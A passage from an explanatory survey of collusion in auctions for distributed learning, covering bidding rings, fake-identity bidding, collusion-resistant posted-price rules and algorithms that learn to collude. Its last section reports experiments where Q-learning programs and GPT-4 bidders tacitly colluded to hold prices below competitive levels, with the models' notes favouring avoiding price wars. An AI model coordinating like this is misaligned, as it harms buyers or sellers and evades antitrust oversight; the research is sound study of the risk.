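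Hagen argues that groups may avoid side deals because antitrust authorities can detect such deals relatively easily. Chen and colleagues expect the law to help less as auctions move online, where it is often unclear which country has jurisdiction. Both can be right, since hospitals that work under contract in one country have a lot to lose from a traceable payment, while anonymous machine owners who already earn tokens can send some to a partner in seconds.

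### How much a ring can cost

How much a colluding pair can raise the buyer's payments depends on the next honest bid. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Collusion-Resistant Worker Recruitment in Crowdsourcing Systems*, give an example with four workers whose costs are 15, 17, 20 and 60. The buyer hires two and pays each the lowest losing bid, which is 20. If the third worker raises its bid to 59, both winners get 59. If there were also a fifth worker bidding 21, the same change would raise each winner's payment by only 1.

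Xiao and colleagues then simulated 5,000 workers with random costs and reputations. In each colluding pair, one member bid honestly and the other raised its bid. A single pair barely changed the buyer's total payment, but 1,000 pairs raised it about fivefold. That figure looks too high for the set-up they describe. One worker in five raised its bid, and even if a random fifth of the workers had stayed away, the price would have risen by only about a quarter, because costs were spread evenly. A safer conclusion is that many small rings together can raise the payment even if each has little effect alone. Xiao and colleagues report that most rings found in studies of spectrum auctions, eBay and peer-to-peer networks had fewer than six members.

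No published federated learning auction seems to include a bidding ring in its experiments. Most designs, including FMore by Zeng and colleagues, assume there are no rings. In *Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022) describe their workers as "independent and non-colluding". Zhang and colleagues prove that workers in their online auction gain nothing by lying about their costs or arrival times, but none of the properties they list concerns a group. The crowdsourcing results are the closest substitute, since those auctions also rank workers by price and reputation.

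### Agreeing to do less work

Winners can also collude after the auction. The 2022 rule for payment after the work divides the budget according to relative performance. If A, B and C all halve their performance, their shares therefore stay at $6.52, $5.22 and $3.26. These shares exceed the caps of $5, $4 and $2.50 that the bids set in advance, so each winner still gets its full cap. This result follows from the published formula and does not come from the published experiments.

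If costs fall in proportion, the three workers together spend $3.20 instead of $6.40. A's profit rises from $3.00 to $4.00, B's from $1.60 to $2.80 and C's from $0.50 to $1.50. All three gain, so they need no side payments.

Cartels often break up because each member is tempted to compete again, but members of this one are tempted to do even less. Once B and C have halved their performance, A gains nothing by working harder, because it already gets its cap. It could lower its performance to about 0.33 and still collect $5. B and C could then lower theirs further, and so on.

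The reputation record is supposed to prevent this. Suppose first that it registers the whole drop. By the paper's update formula, A's reputation falls from 1.0 to about 0.78, B's from 0.8 to 0.60 and C's from 0.5 to 0.34. If the five workers then bid the same on an identical task, A, B and C win again, this time alongside D. The price rises to $5.95 per unit because the budget is divided over less total reputation. If A, B and C now work honestly, they are paid about $1.26 less in total than the first time. This is much less than the $3.20 they saved, though reputation recovers slowly and the loss would continue over later tasks.

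The record would probably not show the slacking at all. In every round, the publisher divides each worker's contribution by the best worker's, so if all three contributions fall by the same proportion, these scores don't change. The other part of the reputation score is trust, which falls when a worker's updates fail a quality check. An update fails only if leaving it out would cut the shared model's error by more than 0.005, and a half-trained update can easily pass.

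The publisher would still see from its own test data that the model was poor, but the payment formula wouldn't reduce pay as a result. A fixed pass mark would work better against this kind of agreement because it stays the same when the whole group gets worse.

### One owner behind several bids

A firm that owns both A and D can raise D's bid to $5.30 and keep the extra $1.52 on A without a partner or a side payment.

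The firm can profit even if both of its workers would have won. Suppose it owns A and C and leaves C out of the auction. D then takes C's place, because its ratio of 5 is below the budget limit for A, B and D, which is 15 ÷ 2.6 = $5.77 per unit. E is still too expensive, so the price becomes $5.77. The firm gives up C's profit of 50 cents and gains 77 cents on A. The publisher pays $15 for a total reputation of 2.6. In the honest auction, it would have paid $11.50 for 2.3.

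The best evidence that this matters comes from a reverse auction in 2016 and 2017, in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought back television stations' licences so that it could sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. The FCC used a falling clock, under which honest bidding was best for the owner of a single station. Doraszelski and colleagues studied what changes when one firm owns several stations.

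They illustrate it with three stations worth 100, 300 and 500. One firm owns the two cheaper stations. Only one station can stay on the air, so the FCC has to buy two, and the clock starts at 900. If everybody is honest, the station worth 500 leaves when the price reaches 500, and the firm gets 500 for each of its stations, a profit of 600. If the firm instead keeps its 300 station out, that station takes the only channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two at the opening price of 900. The firm then makes 800 from one sale, its rival makes 400, and the FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000.

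Withholding a station is profitable if the firm gains more from the higher price on the stations it still sells than it loses by not selling the one it keeps. The best station to withhold is therefore one that would sell for little in the auction but is valuable as a business.

To measure the effect, Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the business value of every eligible station and simulated the auction in 202 local markets. In one simulated run for Philadelphia, the private equity firm NRJ owned a station worth $15.3 million and a tiny one worth $0.2 million. By withholding the tiny one, it gave up $40.6 million in profit but gained $51.8 million on the other. Total payments in that market rose from about $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion. In another equilibrium of the same run, two other owners also each withheld a station, and payments reached $4.0 billion.

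| Simulated national payouts | All stations bid honestly | Owners may withhold stations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FCC's opening target (126 MHz of spectrum) | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| The target it finally met (84 MHz) | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

The lower figure is more relevant because the FCC abandoned the larger purchase when phone companies offered too little. Both figures are averages over several possible equilibria and come from estimated values, not observed bids. The simulated payments are also well below the $10.1 billion that the FCC paid. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their assumptions that every eligible station took part, when fewer than half did, and that owners schemed only within one local market. Relaxing these assumptions suggests that the true effect was larger. At the final target, owners with only one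 station in a market gained 12.9% without scheming themselves, almost as much as the 14.5% that other owners gained.

According to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary of the study, three private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015 for at least $380 million. They sold 19 to the FCC, generally at a substantial profit, and another 26 at a loss soon after the auction. The firms' actual sales are consistent with deliberate withholding, but would look similar if stations had simply dropped out when the price fell too low.

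Doraszelski and colleagues propose forbidding an owner to withhold a station with a low weight in the auction's price formula while selling one with a higher weight. In their simulations, this removes 71% to 89% of the extra payments. A task publisher could adopt a similar rule based on reputation, which would stop a firm that owns A and C from withholding C. But the publisher would need to know which workers have the same owner. The FCC could look up who held each licence, while a publisher whose auction is open to any machine on the internet may have only account names.

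### Invented workers

When accounts are easy to create, a bidder can also invent workers. This is false-name bidding, which computer scientists often call a Sybil attack. In the $15 task, A would gain nothing from an invented worker that loses, because D's real bid would still keep the price at $5. But A can profit from one that wins. Suppose new accounts start with a reputation of 0.5, and A opens one that bids a cent. The account wins, D still loses, and the price stays at $5. A collects $2.50 for uploading a second copy of an update it has already trained.

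Paying bidders after the work doesn't prevent them from submitting copies. A copy scores as well as the original, and leaving it out of the average hardly changes the shared model, so it passes the quality check in the 2022 design.

The agreement scores proposed by Witt, Toyoda and colleagues reward workers whose updates point the same way, so they can even favour copies. In the earlier example, two honest workers earned 0.18 on average. Two copies agree on every number, and subtracting the half they would match by luck gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whenever the server pairs them.

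False names are especially profitable under VCG payments. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that the rule is truthful only if each bidder submits one bid under its own name. Suppose one hospital can supply both the city and the rural scans for $6, and its only rival wants $10 for both. If the hospital bids honestly, it wins and gets $10. If it registers as two clinics that bid $3 each, neither can be replaced without hiring the rival, so each gets 10 − 3 = $7, or $14 in total. With three clinics that each supply a third of the work for $2, the total would be $18, because each identity gets its bid plus the full $4 that the publisher saves by avoiding the rival.

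The trick can backfire if the hospital misjudges the competition. A new bidder selling only city scans for $2 would displace one of the invented clinics and leave the hospital with half the job, which may cost it more than half as much as the whole job.

Auctions can remove the reward for splitting into several identities, but doing so limits the total value they can guarantee. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites earlier work which found that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of m different items that is proof against false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value, or one fifth for nine items.

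For buyers, *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) studies bidders who each own one component of a job but may pretend that it is several, as the hospital did. Its rule makes honest registration the best choice, but the worst-case overpayment, relative to a benchmark for what the job should cost, grows as 2ⁿ with the size n of the problem, and 2ⁿ is about a thousand when n = 10. No other false-name-proof rule can do much better in the worst case. The paper also gives a rule for bidders who own several components, such as a firm that holds both A and D.

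*Budget Feasible Sybil Proof Mechanisms for Crowdsensing*, which concerns paying people to collect data with their phones, notes that auctions with a budget are still open to fake identities and proposes a truthful auction that deters them. Federated learning auctions with a budget are similar, so this design is a natural one to adapt. It would still need a way to deal with copied updates, which are easier to produce than a second set of readings from another street.

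Fake workers are a minor worry where organisations know each other, as in the projects that Kuo, Yadav and Smith studied, because a hospital can't easily pose as two. The risk is greatest in open networks that anyone can join.

Easily created identities can also hurt rings. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves that a ring in a second-price auction is vulnerable to false names if it lets the bidder with the highest value win and shares the whole gain among its members. If A, B, C and D split their $3.50 equally, each gets about 88 cents. If D adds a second account as a fifth member, each share falls to 70 cents and D takes two of them, or $1.40. To prevent this, the ring has to find out who is behind each account, a problem the publisher also faces.

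## Payment rules designed to withstand agreements

D's false bid of $5.30 helps A because A's pay depends on D's bid. A publisher can remove the reason for such deals by setting its prices before anyone answers, so that no worker's pay depends on anyone's bid. Goldberg and Hartline proved that, when bidders can pay one another, essentially no other rule gives complete protection.

### Why only posted prices survive side payments

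A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The publisher can offer different prices to different workers, draw the prices at random, or adjust them for workers' existing reputations, as long as no bid affects any offer.

The theorem concerns t-truthfulness, the standard that allows for side payments, and applies when each bidder has one private number and either wins or loses. In that setting, any rule that protects against collusion by pairs must be a posted price, and a posted price protects against groups of any size. Goldberg and Hartline prove the theorem for a sale, and the version below reverses the proof to cover payments to workers.

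Posted prices are safe against collusion because no worker's answer changes anyone else's offer, so each member of a group adds most to the group's profit by answering honestly. The converse is harder to prove. Suppose a rule is safe against every pair of workers, and consider what happens to A as D's bid rises from $4 to $8.

1. The rule is truthful for single workers, so a small lie costs D little. If D's cost is c and it bids b, it loses at most (b − c) times the resulting drop in its chance of winning.
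2. A and D can't profit together, so A gains at most what D loses.
3. Now split the rise from $4 to $8 into steps of one cent. The publisher doesn't know D's cost, so the rule has to be safe whatever that cost is, including when it equals the bid at the start of a step. In each step, A therefore gains at most one cent times the drop in D's chance of winning.
4. D's chance can't drop by more than 100% in total, so A gains at most one cent over the whole rise. With steps of a hundredth of a cent, it gains at most a hundredth of a cent. A's gain therefore can't be positive.
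5. The same argument, run from $8 down to $4, shows that A can't lose either. D's bid has no effect on A's profit, whatever A's cost, so it has no effect on A's offer. Repeating this for every pair leaves only posted prices.

A worker near the threshold between winning and losing gives up almost nothing by switching from one outcome to the other, so a partner who gains anything from the switch can afford to compensate the worker.

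Goldberg and Hartline call this an impossibility result, because a price that ignores the bids can be very bad. Suppose a seller has one item and three potential buyers, and wants to get at least half the best possible value on average. If only one buyer wants the item, the seller has to offer it to that buyer at an acceptable price at least half the time. The offers can't depend on the other buyers' bids, so when all three want the item, the seller would have to make at least 1.5 sales on average with only one item in stock. The same reasoning rules out any fixed fraction. Revenue can also be low, even with unlimited stock. If values can be anywhere from $1 to $100, every posted-price rule earns, in its worst case, at most about 22% of what the best single price would have earned.

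### What a posted price costs the publisher

In the $15 task, the publisher could post a price per unit of reputation and hire everyone who accepts.

| Posted price per unit | Who accepts | Total reputation | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | A and B | 1.8 | $6.30 |
| $4.50 | A, B and C | 2.3 | $10.35 |
| $6.00 | A, B, C and D | 3.1 | $18.60, which exceeds the budget |

At $4.50 the publisher hires the same team as the truthful auction for $1.15 less, and for $4.65 less than it would pay if D had helped the winners. But only prices from $4 to just under $5 work this well. If the publisher offers less than $4, it loses C. If it offers $5, D also accepts and the total is $15.50. The publisher wanted an auction because it doesn't know where that range lies.

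Dividing the budget by the total reputation of all registered workers gives a price per unit of reputation that is certain to stay within the budget. Here that price is 15 ÷ 3.6 = $4.17, which happens to be enough to hire A, B and C. In a pool of 100 similar workers it would be about 21 cents, and nobody would accept.

If the price is too high, the publisher has to turn some workers away and loses the protection against groups. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) point out in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* that members of a ring will then accept offers they would otherwise refuse, because each acceptance improves the group's odds. Suppose a publisher offers $3 for one small job, which C and an outsider could each do for $2, and draws lots among those who accept. C wins half the time and makes 50 cents on average. If E, whose cost is $4, also accepts and passes the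 work to C, the pair wins two thirds of the time and makes 67 cents on average, while the outsider's chance falls to a third.

Goldberg and Hartline describe a more flexible version in which the publisher approaches workers one at a time, in an order chosen beforehand, and can adapt each offer to earlier answers and stop when the money runs out. This version is group strategy-proof. The first member of a colluding group that the publisher approaches faces a price its partners can't influence, so it can only lose by answering falsely. It may still do so if the others compensate it.

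Posted prices also do not stop invented workers from accepting offers. *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) explains that posted prices can also fail when they are above the revenue-maximising level and a bidder colludes with the party running the sale.

### Learning the price from earlier tasks

A publisher with many tasks can start with a guessed price and adjust it. Goldberg and Hartline cite a method by Blum and colleagues for a seller whose buyers arrive one by one. It bases each offer on how earlier buyers responded. Its revenue can come within any chosen percentage of what the best single price would earn, minus an amount that doesn't grow with the number of buyers.

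In that model each buyer comes only once, whereas workers in distributed learning may return. Suppose the publisher posts $4.50 and raises the price by 10% for the next task whenever fewer than three workers accept. If C refuses the first offer, it gives up a profit of 25 cents. The price then rises to $4.95, which is still too low for D, and C earns about 22 cents more on the second task. C therefore loses slightly by refusing alone, but the higher price also earns A and B a combined 81 cents more. The three workers gain about 79 cents overall, so A and B can easily repay C. The publisher gets less reputation in the first task and pays $1.04 more in the second. If the higher price lasted for two tasks, C would profit from refusing even if A and B paid it nothing.

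The publisher can limit collusion by learning prices from workers who won't take part in the current task, or by fixing one price for a long series of tasks. Splitting the workers into two groups that set each other's price limits, as in Zhang, Wu and Pan's online auction, is not enough, because colluding workers in different groups can still help each other. For plain computing power, the publisher can copy the rates on a large rental marketplace such as Akash, where a few workers would struggle to change prices, but no such reference price exists for a clinic's data.

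### A guarantee that holds most of the time

Goldberg and Hartline also considered a weaker guarantee. For any group of up to t bidders, there is a high probability that no lie can raise the group's total profit. The probability comes from the auctioneer's random choices, so the publisher can still use the bids as long as a small group rarely changes the result.

The main tool is random rounding. Suppose 100 bidders would accept a certain price, and two colluders could shift that count to anywhere between 98 and 102. The auctioneer rounds the count down to a point on a grid where each point is twice the one before, and it draws the grid's position at random. If the grid has points at 79 and 158, every count from 98 to 102 becomes 79 and the pair changes nothing. If a point falls at 99.7, the pair can change the result. For a group of t and a count of n, the chance of such a point is

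log₂( (n + t) / (n − t) )

If 100 bidders would accept, a pair could affect the count 5.8% of the time and a group of ten 29% of the time. If 1,000 would accept, the figures fall to 0.6% and 2.9%. A finer grid makes the count more accurate but weakens the protection. With points 10% apart, a pair among 100 could affect the count 42% of the time.

To sell k identical items, the auctioneer combines rounding with sampling:

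1. It puts each bidder into a sample with probability 1/k and takes the highest bid in the sample as the price. This is a rough estimate of the k-th highest bid.
2. It counts the bids at or above that price and rounds the count up to a point on the random grid.
3. If the rounded count is at most k, it offers the price to everyone. Otherwise it offers the price to each bidder with a probability of k divided by twice the rounded count, and offers the others nothing.
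4. If too many bidders accept, it cancels these offers and runs an ordinary truthful auction.

A group has influence only if one of its members lands in the sample, if a grid point falls within its reach, or if the auctioneer gets to step 4. Adding up the chances gives these upper limits on how often a group could profit. (The paper's expression for the rounding term is too small by about half, which these figures correct. The conclusion that the risk grows in proportion to t/k still holds.)

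| Items for sale | Group of 2 | Group of 10 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 84% | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 6.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

The method could suit a publisher that hires thousands of phones, but it is useless for hiring three workers out of five. Its guarantee on value is also weak. In the worst case, the auction secures an average of at least 1/32 of the best possible total, though typical results should be better. A more practical problem is that the guarantee depends on the size of the colluding group, and one owner with 50 accounts counts as a group of 50.

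### Buying several units from each seller

A publisher may buy hours of computing instead of hiring each worker for one fixed job. Sellers can then trade work with each other as well as money. Hagen studied this case for a buyer of identical units from sellers whose costs rise with each extra unit.

If sellers can trade both money and work, the only safe rule is to pay every seller the same fixed price per unit, possibly with lump sums that don't depend on anyone's reports. The proof first shows, much as Goldberg and Hartline do, that no seller's report can affect another seller's prices. It then shows that the prices must be equal. Suppose the publisher pays A $6 an hour and D $5, and working another hour would cost D $5.50. D won't sell that hour to the publisher, but A can sell the publisher one more hour and pay D $5.75 to do the work, so each gains 25 cents.

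Hagen concedes that some trades are harmless. If the buyer fixes how many hours each seller must supply and what it will pay, sellers who swap hours lower their own costs without raising the buyer's bill. But the buyer can't be sure whether they will swap.

If sellers can coordinate their answers but can't trade money or work, the publisher has more freedom. It can announce a price for each possible number of remaining sellers, with lower prices for smaller numbers. In the original task, workers A to E have costs of $20, $30, $40, $50 and $70. Suppose the prices are $60 for five workers, $45 for four, $42 for three, $35 for two and $25 for one. At $60, E leaves. Four workers remain, so the price drops to $45 and D leaves. A, B and C accept $42 each, and the publisher pays $126, compared with $150 under critical prices.

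A group can gain only if the final price rises, which requires a bidder to stay who would have left if bidding honestly. If D stays at $45, A, B and C each gain $3, but D loses $5 and so has no reason to help. Side payments make the scheme work, because the other three can cover D's $5 loss from their combined $9 gain.

The price falls as workers become scarcer because, if it rose, a worker that was slightly unwilling to accept would stay, hoping others would leave first. Hagen proved that, among rules that pay everyone the same price per unit and treat sellers alike, only such lists are safe in this sense, apart from details that don't affect anyone's profit.

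A list of prices often has no advantage over a single price. If sellers' costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, a buyer that wants to maximize value minus payments does at least as well with a single price. When some sellers leave, the buyer learns nothing about the others' costs, so it has no reason to offer them a different price. A list can help when the buyer knows that certain sellers are probably cheaper, since those sellers are likely to be the ones left at the end.

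Any rule of this kind that protects sellers from losses may buy nothing if costs are high enough, and none can always buy a set quantity from the cheapest sellers. These limits arise because when a group changes its bids but its members' work stays the same, their pay must also stay the same. Critical prices don't meet that condition. If D bids $55 instead of $50, the same three workers do the same work for $5 more each. Hagen's model also has no budget or minimum quantity, so a publisher with $180 to spend still has to choose its prices carefully.

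### Rings whose members hide their costs

Goldberg and Hartline assume that a colluding group acts as one and knows all its members' costs. Members of a real group may lie to one another, because a worker that claims a high cost can ask for a bigger share. A seller can exploit this incentive to lie. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* describes settings in which a seller facing such a group earns as much as it would without collusion.

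Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion for rings that last through many auctions, whose members decide whether to collude by comparing average profits over time rather than their position in one auction. Wu's seller has one item, knows how bidders' values are likely to be spread, and judges each rule by the lowest revenue it could bring in, whether or not the bidders collude. The best rule is a posted price combined with a "knockout", a preliminary auction in which the bidders compete for the right to buy at that price and pay one another. Rings often run knockouts in secret. If the seller runs one openly, honest bidding becomes more profitable and collusion less tempting. If the ring can already maximise its members' joint profit, the seller can leave the knockout to them and only post the price.

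Wu's formula can be used to calculate the cost of this safety. Suppose a publisher values a job at $100, and each of five workers has a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the mirror image of Wu's rule, the publisher offers a fixed price of about $30, finds a willing worker 83% of the time, and gains $58 on average. Without collusion, the best auction would gain it $67. This 13% loss is mild compared with the worst cases of Goldberg and Hartline, mainly because this publisher knows the range of costs. Hidden costs offer no protection if one firm owns both A and D.

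### Using outside information about who colludes

Some designs ask bidders to report which group they belong to as well as their costs. Hagen notes that this can make VCG payments collusion-proof if each bidder belongs to one fixed group. Kudva and colleagues obtain the information elsewhere. Their rule, the Conditional-Posted Price mechanism (C-PoP), relies on a classifier, a program that predicts from data about the bidders which of them are colluding. It sells identical items to bidders who want one each:

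1. The classifier flags the suspected colluders.
2. The auctioneer sets a single price using only the bids of unflagged bidders.
3. Unflagged bidders who bid above that price get items.
4. Any items left over go to flagged bidders who bid above the same price, by lot if there are too many.

The difficult part is setting one price from the unflagged bids without letting any winner influence it. With ten items, the auctioneer first reads every unflagged bid except the ten highest. It can then either stop and set a price at least as high as every bid it has read, or read the next bid up, which rules out that bidder as a winner. It decides by estimating, from the known spread of values, which option will produce more total value.

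If the labels are right, everyone does best by bidding honestly. An unflagged winner can't have influenced the price, because the auctioneer never read its bid. An unflagged loser could raise its bid to win, but the price would then be at least its honest bid, so it would make no profit. For flagged bidders, neither the price nor the number of leftover items depends on their bids. They can pass items among themselves, so they do best by winning every available item worth more to them than the price, and honest bids achieve that.

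The rule, adapted from selling to buying, would work as follows for the original five workers. The classifier flags A and D, and the publisher looks at E's bid of $70 and sets a price of $45 per worker. B and C accept, and the publisher offers the remaining place to A and D. A takes it, so the publisher pays $135 in total. If D bids $70 to help A, the outcome does not change, although it would under critical prices.

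A colluder that the classifier misses can bid low to bring down the price for its partners, but the auction loses at most as much value as if the missed colluders had stayed away. Wrongly flagging an honest bidder does more damage, because that bidder has to compete for leftover items with ring members who overbid to crowd it out. Honest bidding is still its best choice, but the bidder may get nothing. Kudva and colleagues conclude that a classifier should lean towards missing colluders. Their formal limits on the damage assume that the auctioneer knows the distribution of values, that there are more correctly labelled honest bidders than items, and that the ring follows a particular strategy, so a ring with a different strategy could do more harm.

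The tests of C-PoP used 1,000 simulated auctions for each setting. The table shows the results for 110 bidders and 10 items, with 90% of the bidders colluding and values spread evenly. The figures are percentages of what a VCG auction would achieve without collusion.

| Rule | Seller's revenue | Value that honest bidders receive |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 49% | 361% |
| Plain posted price | 95% | 24% |
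| C-PoP, all labels correct | 93% | 172% |
| C-PoP, each bidder flagged by coin flip | 80% | 151% |
| C-PoP, each bidder flagged with 90% probability | 90% | 37% |

Honest bidders do well under VCG because the ring gives up items to lower the price, but this reduces revenue. Plain posted prices protect revenue but let the ring take most of the items. C-PoP avoids both problems even when a coin flip decides which bidders are flagged. Flagging at the true rate of 90% is worse for honest bidders than the coin flip because it limits nearly all of them to leftover items.

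These results favour C-PoP mostly when collusion is very widespread. When 47% of bidders colluded, VCG earned 96% of the normal revenue, as much as C-PoP with perfect labels and more than C-PoP with coin flips (91%). C-PoP with coin flips earned more than VCG only when about three quarters of the bidders colluded. The results also depend heavily on competition. With 20 bidders for 10 items and about 84% of them colluding, C-PoP kept 70% of the revenue with perfect labels and 49% with coin flips, while a plain posted price kept 90%. A publisher that hires half of its applicants is in a similar position.

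A publisher might do better to recruit more workers. Kudva and colleagues prove that, if values come independently from one distribution, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders restores the expected total value under VCG to at least its level without collusion. The tests didn't include a classifier trained on real bids. The program generated labels at random or from an invented "firm size", so the tests don't measure how well a publisher could spot a ring that was trying to hide. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, an earlier version of the paper, proposed a simpler rule called V-PoP and also tested it by simulation.

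As of late 2026, no published auction for distributed learning seems to use C-PoP, Hagen's price lists, or Goldberg and Hartline's sampling and rounding. Researchers have built collusion-resistant auctions for crowdsourced work and radio spectrum. VCG is among the common auction types that Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list for federated learning, although it is vulnerable to bidding rings.

Adapting C-PoP would take some work because it assumes identical items and no budget limit, but workers differ in quality and publishers have limited budgets. A publisher could look for rings through shared owners, shared network addresses or suspiciously similar updates. But two honest hospitals with similar patients may also send similar updates, and wrongly flagging them does more damage than missing a ring.

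## Bidding software that learns to collude

Prices can rise without a bidding ring, which needs messages, trust and often side payments. If the same two machine owners meet in auction after auction, each may find that undercutting starts a price war and that both earn more if neither does it. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which bids settle at levels that suit the bidders without any agreement between them.

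The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion matters in court because US antitrust law generally requires a "meeting of the minds", as Tai (2026) notes in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*. A buyer facing tacit collusion may have no legal case, even though it pays the same inflated price as the victim of a bidding ring. Bidding software makes this problem more pressing because separately owned programs can reach high prices without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude.

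A high price doesn't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that economists define collusion by the bidders' strategies, meaning how each would react if another undercut it. Those reactions are harder to check than prices, and many of the experiments below measure mainly prices.

### Two programs and a million auctions

The best-known auction experiment is by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. Two programs compete to buy an object that is worth 1 to each of them, and they can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Both use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with one number per possible bid, its estimate of the long-run profit from that bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and now and then tries a random one. After each auction, it updates the estimate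 for the bid it made:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest estimate in the table)

The programs have no memory of past auctions and no information about each other. If both bidders were fully rational and met only once, they would bid 0.95 whether the winner paid its own bid (a first-price auction) or the loser's (a second-price auction). Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The second-price auctions ended at 0.95, as theory predicts, but the first-price auctions brought in only 0.24 on average.

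The same simulation also applies to a purchase, because a seller gains from a higher price exactly as a buyer gains from a lower one. If two workers each have a cost of $20 and the publisher will pay at most $100, the publisher would pay about $81 under pay-as-bid and $24 under critical prices.

The low first-price bids come from a cycle:

1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average.
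2. One of them happens to try 0.35. It now wins every time and earns 0.65, so it sticks with 0.35.
3. The other keeps losing. Its estimate for 0.30 falls, and it tries other bids until it also arrives at 0.35.
4. Each wins half the time again but earns only 0.325. The estimates for 0.35 sink, and eventually both programs go back to lower bids.

Neither program is punishing the other, since neither has a memory of what the other did. In a second-price auction the cycle stops because the winner pays the loser's bid. Bidding far above the rival costs no more than bidding slightly above it, so the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, and bids rise to 0.95.

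Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. When they started the programs at 0.40, the second-price bids rose back to the top and the first-price bids stayed low. Letting the programs try only neighbouring bids changed little. But when they added an artificial pull towards low bids, second-price auctions also ended below the competitive level.

### What the bidders find out afterwards

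In the basic experiment, the auctioneer tells bidders only whether they won. Banchio and Skrzypacz then had the auctioneer reveal the lowest bid that would have won, which lets a program update its estimates for all 19 bids at once. First-price bids rose almost to the competitive level. A program that has moved from 0.30 to 0.35 can calculate that its old bid would have lost against its rival's latest bid, so it has no reason to return to 0.30. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to first-price.

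The remedy may not work on more capable software. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a program with a memory of recent bids could use the same information to coordinate.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's good result for second-price auctions also depends on programs that don't remember earlier bids. Suppose the two $20 workers take turns winning under critical prices. The one whose turn it is to lose asks for $100, and the other bids close to $20 and collects $100. The loser can't gain by undercutting, because it would then get only the other's low bid. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, turn-taking is stable in their second-price auction even if a bidder values the next auction's profit at only 3% of today's, compared with 63% in their first-price auction. Critical prices therefore look less safe against programs that can learn to alternate than against the simplest programs.

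Low first-price bids became rarer with three programs, but they returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz made the programs put more weight on future payoffs. Adding a random outside bid pushed the programs' own bids to between 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been best for them.

Two later papers question how widely the result applies. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) argues that it rests entirely on Q-learning, while the main systems on large advertising platforms mostly spread a fixed budget over many auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* shows that first-price auctions can bring in less even without collusion if bidders maximize return on each dollar spent rather than total profit. It adds that low revenue therefore isn't enough to diagnose collusion, though this doesn't make collusion unlikely.

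### Programs that sell to a buyer

Tai's experiment is closer to a task publisher hiring workers, because his programs are sellers in a reverse auction. They have no costs, and the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid. If the buyer's ceiling is $60, each program can bid $0, $10, $20 and so on up to $60, and competition should bring the price down to $10. Unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, Tai's have access to both bids from the previous auction.

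After 100,000 auctions, two programs were asking for about $36 on average across 100 runs. With three programs, the average fell to $20, still twice the competitive price. Tai also looked at how one program had learned to respond after it asked for $40 and its rival undercut it at $30. It bid $10 next, which looks like punishment, though Tai calls the evidence only suggestive.

An earlier study of the same kind of auction, *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024), was more reassuring. It modelled public contracts that go to the lowest bidder and found the rule generally resilient to tacit coordination, though not immune. Bidders choose between a fair price and a higher collusive one, which pays only if everyone chooses it. In an example with three firms and a collusive price 50% above the fair one, a small firm earns 0.75 by undercutting the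 others and 0.28 by colluding. Tai's programs can raise their prices in small steps, whereas these bidders must all switch to the collusive price at once, which may explain much of the difference.

Q-learning is also slow. A training job with an auction in each of its 200 rounds would have to run 500 times to give a program as much practice as Tai's had. Tai notes that firms could lose a lot of money while their programs learn, though more advanced methods may need less time. An owner might also train its program in simulation first.

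### Language models as bidders

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't need such practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 bid in a first-price auction with two bidders, who again valued the object equally. Before each of 300 auctions, the model saw its last 100 results and the notes it had written. The researchers told it to put long-run profit first and didn't mention collusion.

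Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 12 runs each, that differed in one accurate sentence about how auctions work. In the first version, the sentence was a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits. In the second, it was a reminder that higher bids make winning more likely. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the object's value with the first version and 0.6% with the second. This implies that the seller collected about 77% of the value with the first and 99% with the second.

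These bidders were also told the lowest bid that would have won. That feedback restored competition between Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, but it didn't stop the language models from bidding low under the first instructions. An auctioneer therefore can't count on this disclosure to keep bidding competitive when language models do the bidding.

Fish and colleagues looked at the reasons only in their main experiment, where two models set shop prices. Of the 239 sentences about price wars in the models' notes, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers restarted the runs from an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with one of the sentences about avoiding a price war, the model set substantially higher prices. Telling the models to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion, made almost no difference.

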